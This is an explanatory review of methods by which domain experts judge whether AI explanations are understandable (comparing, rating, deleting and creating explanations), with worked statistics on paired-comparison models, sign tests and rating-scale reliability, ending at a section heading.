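# How domain experts evaluate whether AI explanations are understandable: comparing, rating, deleting and creating explanations

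## AI explanations, domain experts and the four tasks

An AI explanation is information for a person about why a model produced an output, or about how the model behaves in general. People need such explanations because most current models learn through training instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training a neural network to label chest X-rays, for example, adjusts a very large set of numbers until labels such as "pneumonia" come out right, and nobody can simply read a reason off those numbers. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to supply reasons people can use.

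Whether an AI explanation succeeds depends partly on its reader. In medicine, engineering, law or journalism, that reader is often a domain expert who has never trained a model. Researchers can use four tasks to test whether such an expert can follow an explanation. The expert can compare two explanations and choose the clearer one, rate one explanation on a scale, delete the parts that do not help, or create their own explanation. These tasks measure different things, and even when the result on any of them is good, the expert may still badly misunderstand what the model does.

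### What an explanation can look like

Feature attribution gives each input a weight for its contribution to the output. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation might list income (−0.4), time in the current job (−0.2) and savings (+0.1), where a negative weight counts against the applicant. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found feature attribution in 58 of 82 user studies, more than any other form of explanation, and 36 of those 58 used no other form. The most common method in the review was SHAP, which comes from cooperative game theory. It estimates how much an input changes the prediction across different combinations of the other inputs, and weights the input accordingly.

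For images, the same idea produces a heatmap, in which warm colours mark the pixels or regions that most influenced the model's output. For example, a red patch might cover the spot on a chest scan where the model detected a nodule.

Rules and trees use conditions instead of weights. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a set of if-then rules for a model that predicts whether a defendant is too risky for bail. One rule classifies a defendant on a felony charge as risky if they have previously failed to appear in court and have at least one prior arrest. A tree arranges such conditions as a series of branching questions.

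A concept list replaces raw inputs with terms from the field. For a lung nodule, it might list a spiculated (spiky) margin as a strong influence and cavitation as a weak one. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes how one such method, TCAV, produces its list. Researchers collect images that show the concept and a contrasting set. They fit a simple classifier that separates the two sets in the model's internal representation, then calculate the fraction of cases in which the concept raises the model's score.

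Free text puts the reasons into sentences: "This customer will probably leave, because the monthly charge is above average, although the contract is a long one." Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, generated such text from SHAP weights by a fixed procedure. The procedure sorts the inputs into those that support the prediction and those that oppose it, describes each number as "above average" or "below average", states the prediction with its supporting inputs in order of weight, and adds the rest as a caveat. A large language model can also write out reasons for its own answer without such a procedure. The results look alike, but the procedure's sentences are based on weights computed from the model, whereas a language model's explanation of its own answer may be a rationalisation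 after the fact, as the radiology review warns.

All these forms can explain a single output (a local explanation) or the whole model (a global one). *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the reasons for one rejected loan application as an example of local interpretability, and the key features that govern galaxy formation as an example of global interpretability. Some methods cover both. SHAP weights, for example, explain one patient's score, and their averages over a cohort show which inputs matter in general. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), people with deep domain knowledge rely less on local explanations of tabular data, since they can often decide from the raw record, and care more about how the model works overall. They ask for global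 explanations less with images and text, because they can look at the highlighted part and judge for themselves. A researcher who tests only local explanations learns little about whether experts could predict what the model will do with the next patient.

### Who counts as a domain expert

A domain expert is a person trained in the field where a model is used, such as a physician for a diagnostic model, a lawyer for a bail model or an engineer for a model that predicts pump failures. A domain expert need not know machine learning. Ziadeh and Knoche distinguish knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI, and a person can be strong in one and a beginner in the others. A lay user, such as a crowd worker, may have none of the three. A machine-learning specialist may know exactly how a SHAP weight is calculated but not whether the lab value it refers to is alarming.

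The word "expert" covers people with different kinds of knowledge. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) divides expertise into formal knowledge, instrumental knowledge (the ability to apply formal knowledge) and personal knowledge, and distinguishes the contexts in which a person holds each. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues used this scheme to sort the participants in their 82 healthcare studies. A medical student has formal knowledge of the domain, a practising diabetes specialist also has instrumental knowledge, and a patient has personal knowledge. Seventy-five studies involved people with formal medical knowledge, and 56 also involved people with substantial practice. Of 116 groups of participants, only nine had knowledge of both medicine and machine learning, and for most groups the researchers did not record what the participants knew about AI.

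Those healthcare numbers make the wider field look better than it is. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues had already excluded 18 studies because the participants lacked relevant knowledge for the task. Ziadeh and Knoche, reviewing AI assistance with data analysis in several fields, found that only 12 of 41 papers tested the system on the domain experts it was meant for. The rest recruited crowd workers or data analysts. A finding that "users" understood an explanation therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to cardiologists.

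Domain experts know the terms, so they can follow a short, technical explanation. They are also valuable because they notice nonsense, such as a heatmap that highlights a scanner label instead of the lung. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts group information into larger units than lay people do. They also suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

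The same knowledge can also mislead experts. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes pathologists who receive ambiguous heatmaps and "fill in the gaps" with their own assumptions, so that they credit the model with something like a pathologist's reasoning. For example, the map shows only a red region, but the pathologist assumes that the model reacted to the shape of the cell nuclei there. The pathologist may then sincerely call the explanation clear, although much of that clarity comes from their own assumptions.

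Experts also differ in which explanations help them. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of research on heatmaps, found only one study that looked at domain expertise. In that study, more expert radiologists benefited more from detailed maps than from coarse ones, while less expert radiologists did better with conventional heatmaps than with colours that carried coded meanings. One study is weak evidence, but it is a reason to report how senior the experts on a panel were.

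### Understandability and the notions next to it

Understandability is how readily a given audience can grasp the content of an explanation, so it depends on who the audience is. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call an explanation "meaningful" if its intended recipients understand it. They note that what counts as meaningful changes as people gain experience with a system.

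A single unclear word can make an explanation hard to understand. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) give the example of a loan refusal that cites the applicant's "income" and "character". Income is familiar, but few people could tell what the bank measured as "character". The scale covers whether people understand what a feature means and how it is measured, and also whether they think it is a sensible input for the prediction. Including this second part is open to question, because someone who thinks a feature doesn't belong in the model may understand it perfectly well and simply disagree with its use.

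Model understanding is what a person knows about the model's behaviour. A physician can understand every word of an explanation and still be unable to predict how the model would treat a slightly different patient. Forward simulation tests this ability to predict. People also misjudge how well they understand a model. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a research seminar, distinguish perceived understanding, which a questionnaire can measure, from actual understanding, which needs questions with right and wrong answers. They recommend measuring both, because users who overestimate their understanding may rely on the system too much.

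Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what the person already believes about the field. A radiologist would find a heatmap plausible if it highlighted the lesion they would have circled. Plausibility depends on who is judging. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that when language models explain their own answers, people with different backgrounds will accept different explanations, and several may be valid at once.

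The literature does not separate plausibility from understandability, and this causes more confusion than any other overlap among these terms. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines plausibility in terms of both persuasiveness and understandability. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), which sorts the terms in use, records a definition of "comprehensibility" under which an explanation should resemble the reason a human expert would have picked as correct. By that definition, a plainly worded explanation that contradicts the expert is incomprehensible. Anyone who reads that experts found a method "comprehensible" has to check what the researchers asked those experts.

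Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Phillips and colleagues call it explanation accuracy and treat it as a separate principle, since a system can give meaningful explanations that are not accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the view from earlier work that faithfulness comes in degrees, and gives an example of accuracy without readability. If one system is trained to describe a model's internal states in text, and a second to reconstruct the states from that text, the pair may develop a private code of repurposed words that allows accurate reconstruction but is meaningless to a human reader.

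Even skilled experts cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because the evidence is in the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have only indirect tests of faithfulness, and that the results can differ between tasks and models. One such test is to scramble the model's learned numbers and generate the explanation again. The radiology review reports that several popular heatmap methods produced similar pictures after the scrambling, which suggests that the pictures depended more on edges and textures in the image than on anything the model had learned. A radiologist could not have detected this by looking at one of the pictures.

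Usefulness and trust are less closely related to understandability. An explanation is useful if it helps someone do a job, such as finding an error or choosing a treatment, and even a clear explanation may not help. Trust is an attitude towards the system. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish it from reliance, the behaviour of following the system's recommendations, which researchers can observe directly. Both trust and reliance can increase for bad reasons.

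### A clear explanation that is false, and a true one that looks wrong

Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that a misleading explanation can increase experts' trust in a model. They built a bail model that used race and gender. One of its rules classed African American defendants as risky if they were male and did not pay rent. Their explanation of the model left out race and gender and instead used features people expect in a bail decision, such as earlier time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when shown this explanation than when shown its actual rules.

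The false explanation was not sloppy. Lakkaraju and Bastani define the error L(E, B) of an explanation E as the average disagreement between its outputs and those of the model B, and its fidelity as 1 − L(E, B). They proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity, with L(E, B) = 0, and still mislead. Correlation makes this possible. If the permitted features together give away a defendant's race, then rules about permitted features can reproduce the decisions of a model that uses race. Their general condition is

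L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

where E is the best unrestricted explanation, ε_R is the error of the best permissible model when it imitates B, ε_A is the further loss from explaining that permissible model in permissible terms, and ε₊ is the error that users will tolerate. Whenever an untrustworthy model meets the condition, a misleading explanation exists that is accurate enough to pass. So fidelity in this sense, a match of outputs, is weaker than faithfulness, which also requires the right reasons. (Stumpf and colleagues use "fidelity" for the stronger notion.)

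The study measured the experts' trust, not how clear they found the rules. But the procedure that built the explanation also favored short rules with little overlap, so they were designed to be readable. The rules were also plausible, and the experts' knowledge of bail decisions did not protect them from being misled, because the explanation was designed to fit that knowledge.

Chest X-rays provide the opposite case. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and physicians often treat it with a drain through the chest wall. The radiology review describes models that learned to detect the drain instead of the collapse. A faithful heatmap for such a model highlights the drain. Any radiologist can understand this heatmap at a glance and see that the model is looking at the wrong thing, and exposing that error is the heatmap's main value. If a questionnaire then asks how good the explanation is, a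 radiologist who gives it a low score is blaming the explanation for a fault in the model.

A strange explanation does not always mean the model is faulty. The model may have picked up a real pattern that the field has not noticed. The expert cannot tell which from the explanation alone and needs data on how the model performs when the odd factor is absent. The review gives related advice for cases where two explanation methods disagree sharply about the same image. It warns that choosing the one that fits clinical intuition introduces confirmation bias and defeats the purpose of the check. Experts face this temptation whenever they have to pick the better of two explanations.

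### Three levels of evaluation, and what the expert has already seen

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, physicians diagnose patients, and the researcher checks whether the explanation leads to better diagnoses. An important baseline is how well explanations by humans help other humans do the same task. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Lay people can often take part, which allows larger samples and lowers costs. Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of rules. This makes most sense once studies with people have shown that the proxy tracks something people care about.

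The four tasks don't quite fit this scheme. Their participants are domain experts, as in application-grounded evaluation, but the activity is human-grounded, because a physician who compares two explanations is not treating a patient. Doshi-Velez and Kim list the forced choice between two explanations as a human-grounded task and describe it as a basic, quantitative test of face validity. They also ask that the claim match the type of evaluation. A panel of senior cardiologists lends authority to a result, but their judgement of an explanation is not evidence that it improves care.

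The four tasks also differ in whether people see an explanation first. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) distinguish feedback on an existing explanation from input that people give without having seen one. They describe two ways to collect feedback. People can choose the best of several machine explanations, which allows a direct comparison of methods. Or they can edit an explanation by rejecting wrong features and adding missing ones, and the distance between the original and the edited version is then used to measure the original's quality. The results of both procedures hold only for the explanations under review, and seeing an explanation may also influence people's opinions. Mohseni and Ragan expect users to pick the explanation that best matches their own logic and background knowledge, and so to judge by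 plausibility.

For input without a preview, people see the case and the output label and mark the features they think belong to that label. Because their marks don't depend on any particular machine explanation, researchers can reuse them to check many methods (Mohseni and Ragan built a benchmark this way). But the marks show only which features people would use themselves. If the model used different features, an accurate explanation of it will score badly against the marks.

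Mohseni and Ragan describe two kinds of feedback, comparing and deleting, which is the part of editing that only removes material. Rating is also feedback, because the expert reacts to an existing explanation. Creating is input without a preview, provided that the expert writes before seeing the model's explanation. An expert who writes afterward is editing, and may repeat the model's factors without noticing.

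### A patient likely to return

One invented example illustrates all four tasks. A hospital uses a model to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. The model gives the average patient a risk of 18%. It gives one woman with heart failure a risk of 54% and flags her, with the following explanation. The weights are in percentage points and add up to the 36-point difference between her risk and the average.

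| Factor | This patient | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency admissions in the past year | 3 | +16 |
| Telephone number changed in the past year | yes | +9 |
| Billing code 7Q-114 | present | +8 |
| Kidney function | reduced | +7 |
| Lives with a partner | yes | −4 |

Suppose the list is faithful, meaning the model really does use these factors with these weights. The billing code is then accurate but meaningless to a physician. A clerk in the accounts office would recognise it at once as a stay on the observation ward, so whether the code is understandable depends on who reads it. Every physician knows what a new telephone number means, but many will think it has nothing to do with heart failure. Yet in this hospital's records, patients with a new number do come back more often. A physician may supply a reason, perhaps that follow-up calls go astray, but the list doesn't give one and the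 model has no access to one.

In the comparing task, the physician would see this list next to a second explanation of the same prediction, such as a short paragraph, and pick the one that is easier to understand. In the rating task, the physician would score statements about the list, such as "I understand why the model flagged this patient", from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). In the deleting task, the physician would cross out any of the five factors that seem unhelpful, wrong or unclear. In the creating task, the physician would see the patient's record and the model's prediction, but not the list, and write down the factors that account for the flag.

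## Comparing: choosing the more understandable of two explanations

A comparing task is a forced choice when the expert has to pick one of the two explanations. Experts learn the task quickly because they need neither a scale nor a definition of clarity. Setting up the task takes more thought, because several details can change which explanation the expert picks.

### Setting up the comparison

In the hospital example, a physician reads the heart-failure patient's record and the model's prediction. The physician then sees the list of weighted factors and the short paragraph side by side and answers the question "Which explanation did you understand better?"

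Both explanations must concern the same patient, because otherwise the physician might pick the one for the easier case. Ideally they also concern the same model. *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) asked 56 teachers to compare four explanations of whether a student would pass an online course, but each explanation came from a different model. A teacher's verdict could therefore reflect the model as well as its explanation. The researchers also had to heavily rework the output of two models before non-technical readers could use it, so the teachers were partly judging that editing.

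The researcher hides the source of each explanation, since physicians may read a colleague's text more charitably than a machine's. The researcher also randomises which explanation appears first, because some people favour the first or left-hand option regardless of its content. Counting how often a physician chooses that option can reveal this bias, since random placement should make the figure about half. *CLR-voyance* (2026) applies the same check to five AI judges of clinical answers. One judge chose the answer in position A 67% of the time on one group of cases.

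Detecting careless answers requires a separate check. In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), people compared layouts, and some pairs contained a strong layout and an empty one. Anyone who picks the empty one is probably clicking at random. For the physicians, some pairs could similarly include an explanation that clearly belongs to another patient.

### Ties, degrees and rankings

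If a comparison doesn't allow ties, a physician who sees no difference between two explanations has to pick one arbitrarily, and the results don't show that indifference. *SIDU* (2020) describes a comparison that allowed ties. Two ophthalmologists looked at heatmaps from two methods for 100 photographs of the back of the eye, and could select both maps if they seemed similar. The first ophthalmologist chose the new method for 84% of the images, the older one for 2%, and both for 14%. However, a tired expert can use a tie option to avoid a hard decision.

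Experts can grade their preference on a scale, for example from "A much clearer" to "B much clearer", instead of only picking one explanation. This records how strong the preference is, although one physician may say "much" where another would say "slightly". Researchers can also ask for a separate score for each explanation in a pair. In *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026), 17 people scored both texts in each of 12 pairs from −3 to +3, which produced 204 comparisons and 408 scores. Separate scores show whether people liked either text at all, but each pair takes two answers instead of one.

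An expert can rank more than two explanations at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had ten experts compare behaviours of simulated agents, two at a time and in larger groups. Most found the group display more efficient, while one preferred pairs for their simplicity. The group display's advantage may not carry over to explanations, because a physician ranking five paragraphs has to keep all five in mind.

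*From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of explanations for smart homes, included "no explanation" among the options that people ranked, and it generally came last. This option is easy to add and useful, because an explanation that ranks below no explanation has failed, even if it ranks above another one.

### How the wording changes the question

Experts asked "Which explanation is better?" can each choose their own criteria. One physician may choose the more accurate explanation, another the shorter one, and a third the one easier to read aloud to a patient. Asking "Which is clearer?" directs attention to the text. Rossberg and colleagues instead asked "Which did you understand better?", which is about the reader, but readers may be mistaken about how well they understood.

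Sometimes the wording of the question hardly affects which explanation experts choose. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026) tested new explanations of controllers that plan ahead, such as one that starts cooling a greenhouse before the sun heats it. Seven experts, four of them control engineers, compared these with explanations from LIME, a common feature-attribution method. They chose the new explanations 68% of the time when asked which better identified the root cause, 65% when asked which better accounted for the timing, and 62% when asked which would better support decisions in a control room. Naagarajan and colleagues do not report the number of comparisons, so these small differences may be due to chance.

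In other studies, which explanation people prefer depends on the criterion they are asked to judge. Participants in *From Facts to Foils* compared causal explanations, which say what triggered an event in the home, with counterfactual ones, which say what would have had to be different. They strongly preferred the causal explanations for their language and slightly preferred the counterfactual ones for their content. The teachers in the study by Swamy and colleagues scored four explanations on five criteria, and the same model's explanations ranked first for completeness and last for conciseness. Asking those teachers only which explanation was "best" would mainly have shown how each of them weighed detail against length.

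A study of understandability needs to give experts a single criterion for choosing between explanations, and its report needs to quote that criterion exactly. Otherwise, a result such as "experts preferred A" is hard to interpret.

### From choices to numbers

Suppose 20 physicians each make one choice, and 14 pick the paragraph (A) over the list (B). The usual way to analyse such data is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every explanation a strength. If a is the strength of A and b the strength of B, then

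P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

The odds that A wins are exp(a − b), so the log-odds are a − b. In the example, the estimate of a − b is ln(14/6), or about 0.85. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) uses the same formula for choices between explanations of what people could change to get a different decision from a model.

The model becomes useful with three or more explanations, since with two it only restates the 14-to-6 split. Suppose 12 of 20 physicians also prefer the list to a bar chart (C). Multiplying the odds gives 14/6 × 12/8 = 3.5, so the model predicts that physicians will choose the paragraph over the chart in 3.5/4.5, or 78%, of choices. If they prefer the chart instead, a single scale of strength does not describe their judgements. They may, for instance, be comparing the paragraph and the list on length but the list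 and the chart on familiarity.

The 14-to-6 split could also be due to chance. A sign test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If the physicians had no preference, each choice would be like a fair coin toss, and the probability of 14 or more heads in 20 tosses is 60,460/1,048,576, or about 0.058. Including splits at least this uneven in favour of the list doubles this to a two-sided p of about 0.12, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. A 15-to-5 split would have met that threshold (p ≈ 0.04).

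Twenty choices are too few to tell whether physicians prefer the paragraph. The 70% share who chose it is consistent with a true preference anywhere from just under 50% to about 85%, so the result does not show that the two explanations are equally clear. If 40 physicians had split 28 to 12, the same share would have given a p-value of about 0.02.

The sign test also assumes that the choices are independent, which is reasonable if 20 physicians choose once each. Suppose instead that four physicians each compare explanations for five patients. Three prefer prose and choose the paragraph five, five and four times, while the fourth prefers lists and never chooses it. The total is again 14 of 20, but the evidence is much weaker. Three physicians favor the paragraph and one favors the list, and four fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time. By adding patients, the researcher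 would learn more about these four physicians but very little about physicians in general.

A mixed-effects model deals with this by giving each person their own leaning. In its logistic form, the log-odds that physician s chooses A for patient i are

β + u_s + v_i

where β is the average preference, u_s is how far this physician departs from it, and v_i is how far this patient's pair of explanations does. The model estimates how widely the u and v values vary. If the physicians differ a lot, the uncertainty around β grows, as it should. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) builds the same idea into the Bradley-Terry model, so that each explanation's strength can vary from person to person. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of such methods, also covers versions with three response categories, which can keep ties as a separate answer.

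Rossberg and colleagues asked 60 members of the public to compare explanations built from features that other people had rated as understandable with explanations built from the most informative features. Each participant judged five pairs about telephone customers and five about medical data. For the telephone customers, β was 0.60 in favour of the more understandable features, and participants' leanings had a standard deviation of 1.08. A participant with an average leaning would therefore choose the more understandable version about 65% of the time. Someone one standard deviation above the average would choose it 84% of the time, and someone one standard deviation below would choose it 38% of the time, so a sizeable minority leaned the other way. Differences between participants accounted for about a quarter of the variance in each dataset.

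The number of pairs also limits the size of a study. With k explanations there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so three explanations make three pairs, five make ten, and ten make 45. Comparing every pair of five explanations for each of 20 patients would take 200 choices. Experts don't have to make all of them, because the Bradley-Terry model can handle incomplete or unbalanced sets of pairs, as *MedArena* (2026) notes in its analysis of clinicians' choices between AI answers. The pairs they do compare must still link every explanation to the others, either directly or through other explanations.

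### What a choice reveals and what it hides

Comparing two explanations is a good way to detect small differences between them. A strict physician and a generous one may score the same paragraph very differently, yet both can notice that it is easier to read than the list. In the study by Naagarajan and colleagues, the seven experts agreed little when they scored explanations on a scale, but majorities favoured the same method in direct comparisons. In the experiment by Rossberg and colleagues, choices between explanations also showed a significant difference, but separate ratings of the same explanations did not.

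Although this method is sensitive, its results are purely relative. Adding 10 to both a and b leaves every probability in the Bradley-Terry formula unchanged, so no number of choices can show whether either explanation is understandable at all. All 20 physicians might prefer a list with one obscure billing code to a list with three and still be unable to follow the one they chose.

An overall preference can also hide a lot of disagreement. *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025) used 58 user reviews of the Spotify app that called for an explanation. For each review, a group of requirements engineers (people who specify what software should do) wrote a short explanation, and ChatGPT wrote another. Fourteen users, who didn't know which was which, chose the human-written text 447 times and ChatGPT's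 365 times.

That is 55% to 45%, and a chi-square test against an even split gave p = 0.004. But the test treated all 812 choices as independent, although only 14 people made them, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The human-written text won a majority on 18 of the 58 items and ChatGPT's on nine, while the other 31 had no clear majority. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.16. These results don't justify concluding that human-written explanations are generally clearer.

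The app's users were lay people, and the texts explained an app rather than a model's output. In a parallel comparison, eight requirements engineers chose between human-written and ChatGPT-written software requirements. They preferred the human versions by 296 to 168 and agreed with each other more than the app's users did, with a kappa of 0.49. This is weak evidence that trained people agree more within their own field, though the engineers were judging requirements rather than explanations.

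Choosing between two explanations does not show why someone preferred one. When Obaidi and colleagues asked users for their reasons, they cited relevance and correctness more often than clarity. Users who lacked the knowledge to check a text could judge only its plausibility, meaning whether it seemed correct. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), some people liked an explanation because it was complete, others liked one that briefly named the key problem, and some seemed to favour whatever fitted their prior beliefs.

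In the hospital example, the physicians may have chosen the paragraph because it is prose, because it is short, or because it leaves out billing code 7Q-114. The last possibility should worry the hospital, because the code added 8 percentage points to this patient's predicted risk, and the physicians would have preferred an explanation that omits something the model used. To find out which reason applies, the researcher can ask for a reason after each choice, or change one thing at a time, for example by comparing two paragraphs that differ only in whether they mention the code.

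People can even prefer an explanation that they know does not fit. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations of agents in a simulated rescue mission, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. One method extracted rules that approximated the agent's strategy and had a language model put them into words. The other gave the language model only examples of what the agent had done. Twenty-nine participants marked on a five-point scale which of two explanations better helped them understand the agent's next action.

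Participants showed no significant preference between the two methods, but in a separate task, their odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move were about 14 times higher with the rule-based explanations. They also preferred explanations by a human expert to the rule-based ones, although neither led to significantly better predictions. In interviews afterwards, some participants acknowledged that an explanation from the rival method did not match the agent's strategy, even though they had liked it at least as much as the rule-based one. They suggested that it could still be valid for an agent with a different strategy.

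These participants were university students, and a rescue specialist might have judged more strictly. Still, the question was carefully worded to ask about understanding the agent, yet people chose on other grounds. Expertise does not fully prevent this either. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that clinicians can prefer an answer that they themselves score lower on accuracy or harmlessness.

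### Faults that appear only side by side

Comparing can also expose errors that an expert would miss when looking at one item at a time. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability experts, who study the inner workings of models, checked explanations of a language model's internal features. These features are signals that respond to particular patterns in text, unlike inputs such as kidney function. The explanations were short descriptions that other language models had written from examples of text that activated each feature.

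The experts began with pairs of similar features. In one pair, the first feature responded to words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second responded only to "state". Each description was accurate, and neither feature looked faulty alone. One expert compared the two and saw that the model's signals had been divided at an arbitrary point, since the first feature covered every "sta" word except "state".

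In this task, the experts compared two features and the evidence for each, whereas the physicians compare rival explanations of one prediction. Seeing related cases together helps in both tasks. For example, a physician who sees very different explanations for two similar patients can ask why they differ.

The same study shows that what an expert reads first can affect their judgement. For each feature, the screen displayed examples of text alongside phrases shared by several machine-written descriptions. One expert read the phrases first. For one feature the phrase was "missing", so the expert searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and marked the description as inadequate. The expert later looked more closely, found paraphrases such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two more features. It did not happen with the other two experts,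 who formed their own idea from the examples before reading the phrases.

Three experts are far too few to estimate how common such anchoring is, but Kim and colleagues recommend showing the evidence before the machine's interpretation, which takes little effort. In the hospital, physicians would read the patient's record before seeing either explanation. The explanation they read first may still influence how they read the second. Random order spreads this influence evenly across a panel but doesn't remove it from any one physician's choice.

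## Rating: scoring an explanation on a scale

A researcher can ask the physician to rate the paragraph on a scale to learn how clear it is, not only whether it is clearer than the list.

### Items, anchors and totals

The statements on a rating scale, such as "I understand why the model flagged this patient", are called items. The numbered answers need labels, called anchors, such as "strongly disagree" for 1 and "strongly agree" for 5, so that each physician doesn't have to guess what a 3 means.

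A five-step scale has a neutral middle, while a scale with four or six steps forces the physician to lean one way. For some qualities, such as complexity, the middle is the best rating. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations by 206 people. Complexity was scored from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal. The mean can mislead badly on such a scale, because an explanation that half the raters find far too simple and the other half find far too complex averages 0, the ideal score.

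Most scales have several items, because an odd word may affect the answer to any single one. Some include reversed items, where agreement counts against the explanation, such as "This explanation contains irrelevant details". On a scale from 1 to 5, the researcher subtracts the answer to a reversed item from 6 before adding up the scores. Someone who ticks "agree" for every item without reading gets 4 points for each ordinary item but 2 for each reversed one, so the researcher can easily spot the contradiction.

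### Three scales and the evidence behind them

*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) proposed the System Causability Scale, modelled on a popular questionnaire about software usability. It has ten items, including "I understood the explanations within the context of my work" and "I could change the level of detail on demand". The respondent rates each item from 1 to 5, and the score is the total divided by 50. As an illustration, a doctor in Ottawa rated a heart disease risk calculator. The ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86.

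That score is less impressive than it looks, because the lowest possible result is 0.20 and a doctor who answers "neutral" to every item gives 0.60. The usability questionnaire reverses every second item, but this scale reverses none, so ticking "agree" ten times produces 0.80. Some items concern the software around the explanation, so a perfectly clear printed explanation would lose points because nobody can change its level of detail. Holzinger and colleagues offered the doctor's ratings only as an example and announced an evaluation study, so their paper proposes the scale but doesn't validate it.

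*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents an explanation satisfaction scale. One item is "I understand this explanation of how the … works", with the name of the software, algorithm or tool filled in. Another covers whether the explanation has enough detail. To check content validity, meaning whether the items cover what the scale is meant to measure, 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers, many of them computer scientists, marked each item as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Average agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 in different groups, on an index from −1 to +1 with a recommended minimum of 0.50. Many participants found the only reversed item confusing, and Hoffman and colleagues recalculated the results without it.

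Hoffman and colleagues then tested whether the scale could separate good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of things like cruise control. Experts had written the good versions, while Hoffman's team had made the bad ones sparse and added irrelevant details and some false statements. The good versions averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference is large, but with so few raters it was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p < 0.08). The paper also reports an F statistic of .455, which would mean a p of about 0.5. The decimal point is probably misplaced, since 4.55 would fit the reported p. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but the test gives only limited support for this because no domain expert judged a model from their own field.

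Rossberg and colleagues tested the Feature Understandability Scale much more thoroughly. They adapted some of their first items from the System Causability Scale, interviewed six experts, held two small focus groups with lay people and ran a pilot with 89 participants. They then recruited 1,440 members of the public online, each of whom rated three of nine features, such as credit score or tumour stage. They used factor analysis on half of the data to look for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together, then checked that the same groups appeared in the other half.

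Two groups did: knowledge of the feature ("I know what this feature measures") and its role in the prediction ("I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome"). A model that merged them fitted the data much worse. This is good evidence about how people's answers are structured, but it doesn't show that people who claim to know what a feature measures really do. A hospital would also have to check whether the scale works the same way with physicians.

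### Whether the items belong together

Researchers usually report a scale's internal consistency, which is the degree to which its items rise and fall together. The most common measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals)

where k is the number of items. Suppose four physicians rate the list of weighted factors on three items:

| Physician | I understand it | It has enough detail | It seems complete | Total |
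|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The variances of the three items are 1.67, 1.67 and 2.00, which add up to 5.33. The variance of the totals is 13.33. Alpha is therefore 3/2 × (1 − 5.33/13.33), or 0.90. If the items had been unrelated, the variance of the totals would also have been 5.33, and alpha would have been 0.

An alpha of 0.90 is conventionally considered high. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for their scale and an average correlation of 0.71 between items. One of these figures is probably wrong, because eight items with that correlation would normally give an alpha of about 0.95. Rossberg and colleagues report values between 0.85 and 0.92 for omega, a related measure.

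A high alpha can reflect differences in how generously raters mark, not only in how well they understand an explanation. All four physicians in the example judged the same explanation, so every difference between their totals comes from the physicians. The first physician may have understood the list better than the fourth or may just be a more generous marker, and alpha would be 0.90 in both cases.

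### Lenient and strict raters

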